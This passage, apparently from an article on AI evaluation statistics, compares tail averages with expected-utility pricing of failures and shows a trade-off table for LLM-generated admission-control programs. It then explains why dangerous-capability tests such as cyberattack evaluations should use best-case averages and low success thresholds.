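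### The expected-utility objection

An economist might object that a tail average is unnecessary if each failure is priced by its harm, as Zellinger and Thomson propose, because giving severe failures extra weight would then count their harm twice.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) shows how to do such a calculation without knowing exactly what a failure costs. It assigns a value to each verified success, subtracts a loss each time the agent's checker accepts a failed task as complete, and finds the loss at which a change breaks even. Suppose a stricter checker leads to two fewer successes per 100 tasks but three fewer undetected failures. If a success is worth €10 and running costs are the same, the stricter checker is worth using when an undetected failure costs more than €6.67. An operator who is sure that such a failure costs hundreds of euros can adopt the checker without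 further analysis.

Ranking systems by tail average can also lead to odd choices. Systems C and D from the earlier proof both had a tail average of 0.5, but tossing a coin to choose between them for each task gave 0.375. Someone who ranked systems this way would consider C and D equally good, yet would accept a system worse than either to avoid the coin toss. The independence axiom of expected-utility theory rules this out, because it implies that a mixture of two equally good options is as good as either.

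But few operators of a new AI system know the probabilities required for this calculation. The tail average is the lowest the mean could fall if each outcome were at most 1/α times as likely as declared. That is a good reason to require a minimum tail average, but a weak reason to keep maximising it once the system meets the requirement.

### What everyone else gives up

A demanding tail requirement can make most users worse off to benefit a few. Karimi and colleagues measured this trade-off in a problem where a program decides which requests to admit to a processor with limited capacity. They had a language model write programs to replace a first-come, first-served rule, and varied only what each search rewarded. The table gives averages over five searches, as percentages of the old rule's average value.

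| What the search rewarded | Mean gain | Streams of requests that did worse | Average change on the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 29.8% | 7.5% | −9.2% |
| Mean difference, with harder training cases | 39.0% | 10.4% | −12.2% |
| 95th percentile of the differences | 12.3% | 0.2% | +4.1% |
| Paired tail average | 12.3% | Under 0.01% | +6.0% |

The programs selected for their mean score rejected small requests to keep capacity free for larger ones that might arrive later. This worked well on long streams, but short streams often ended with unused capacity. Adding harder cases to the training set didn't help, because the search still let gains elsewhere outweigh the losses.

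A company that owned all the streams and cared only about their total value should choose a program with the higher mean. The 12.3% gain that leaves almost nobody worse off would be easier to defend if each stream belonged to a different customer. This trade-off didn't appear in two other problems, packing virtual machines and placing servers, where the search that rewarded the paired tail average also found programs with larger mean gains, by 14% and 66%.

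READY's structure suits this decision because it treats tail risk as a limit and chooses the cheapest arrangement within it. An evaluator could similarly choose the system with the highest mean among those that pass the tail test. They should also calculate how much the mean would rise if the tail limit were slightly looser, since a strict limit can lower the mean a lot.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

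The tail average is the wrong measure of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, because high scores indicate danger and an attacker can ignore the model's failures. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on 5% of hacking tasks and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.04 and its tail average is 0, but its average over the 5% of tasks where it scores highest is 0.8.

The average over the best share α follows from measures already defined:

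U(α) = (M − (1 − α) T(1 − α)) / α,

where M is the mean and T(1 − α) is the average over everything outside that best share.

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, takes a similar approach. It groups tasks by difficulty, measures the model's success rate at each level and sets a low threshold, such as 10%. The model's capability level is the highest difficulty level at which its success rate is above the threshold. If a model succeeds on 95%, 60%, 30%, 12% and 1% of attempts at five increasing levels, its capability level is 4. With a threshold of 50%, it would be 2.

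A low threshold makes sense because attackers can often try again. With a 12% chance of success on each independent attempt, 18 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Retrying is harder if a failed attempt alerts the target, so the threshold should depend on the attack.

The other precautions are also reversed. The unfavourable confidence limit is now the upper one, and a model passes only if that limit is below the dangerous level. A small test tends to understate the best results, which again favours the developer. Tests that reject correct solutions now make a model look safer, and so do refusals that an attacker could get round.

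Irregular also points out that an attack can usually succeed through several combinations of skills, and a model is dangerous if it has any one of those combinations. A model that is good at finding software flaws but poor at writing deceptive emails may still be able to complete an attack that needs no emails. Averaging its scores across the two skills would hide this.
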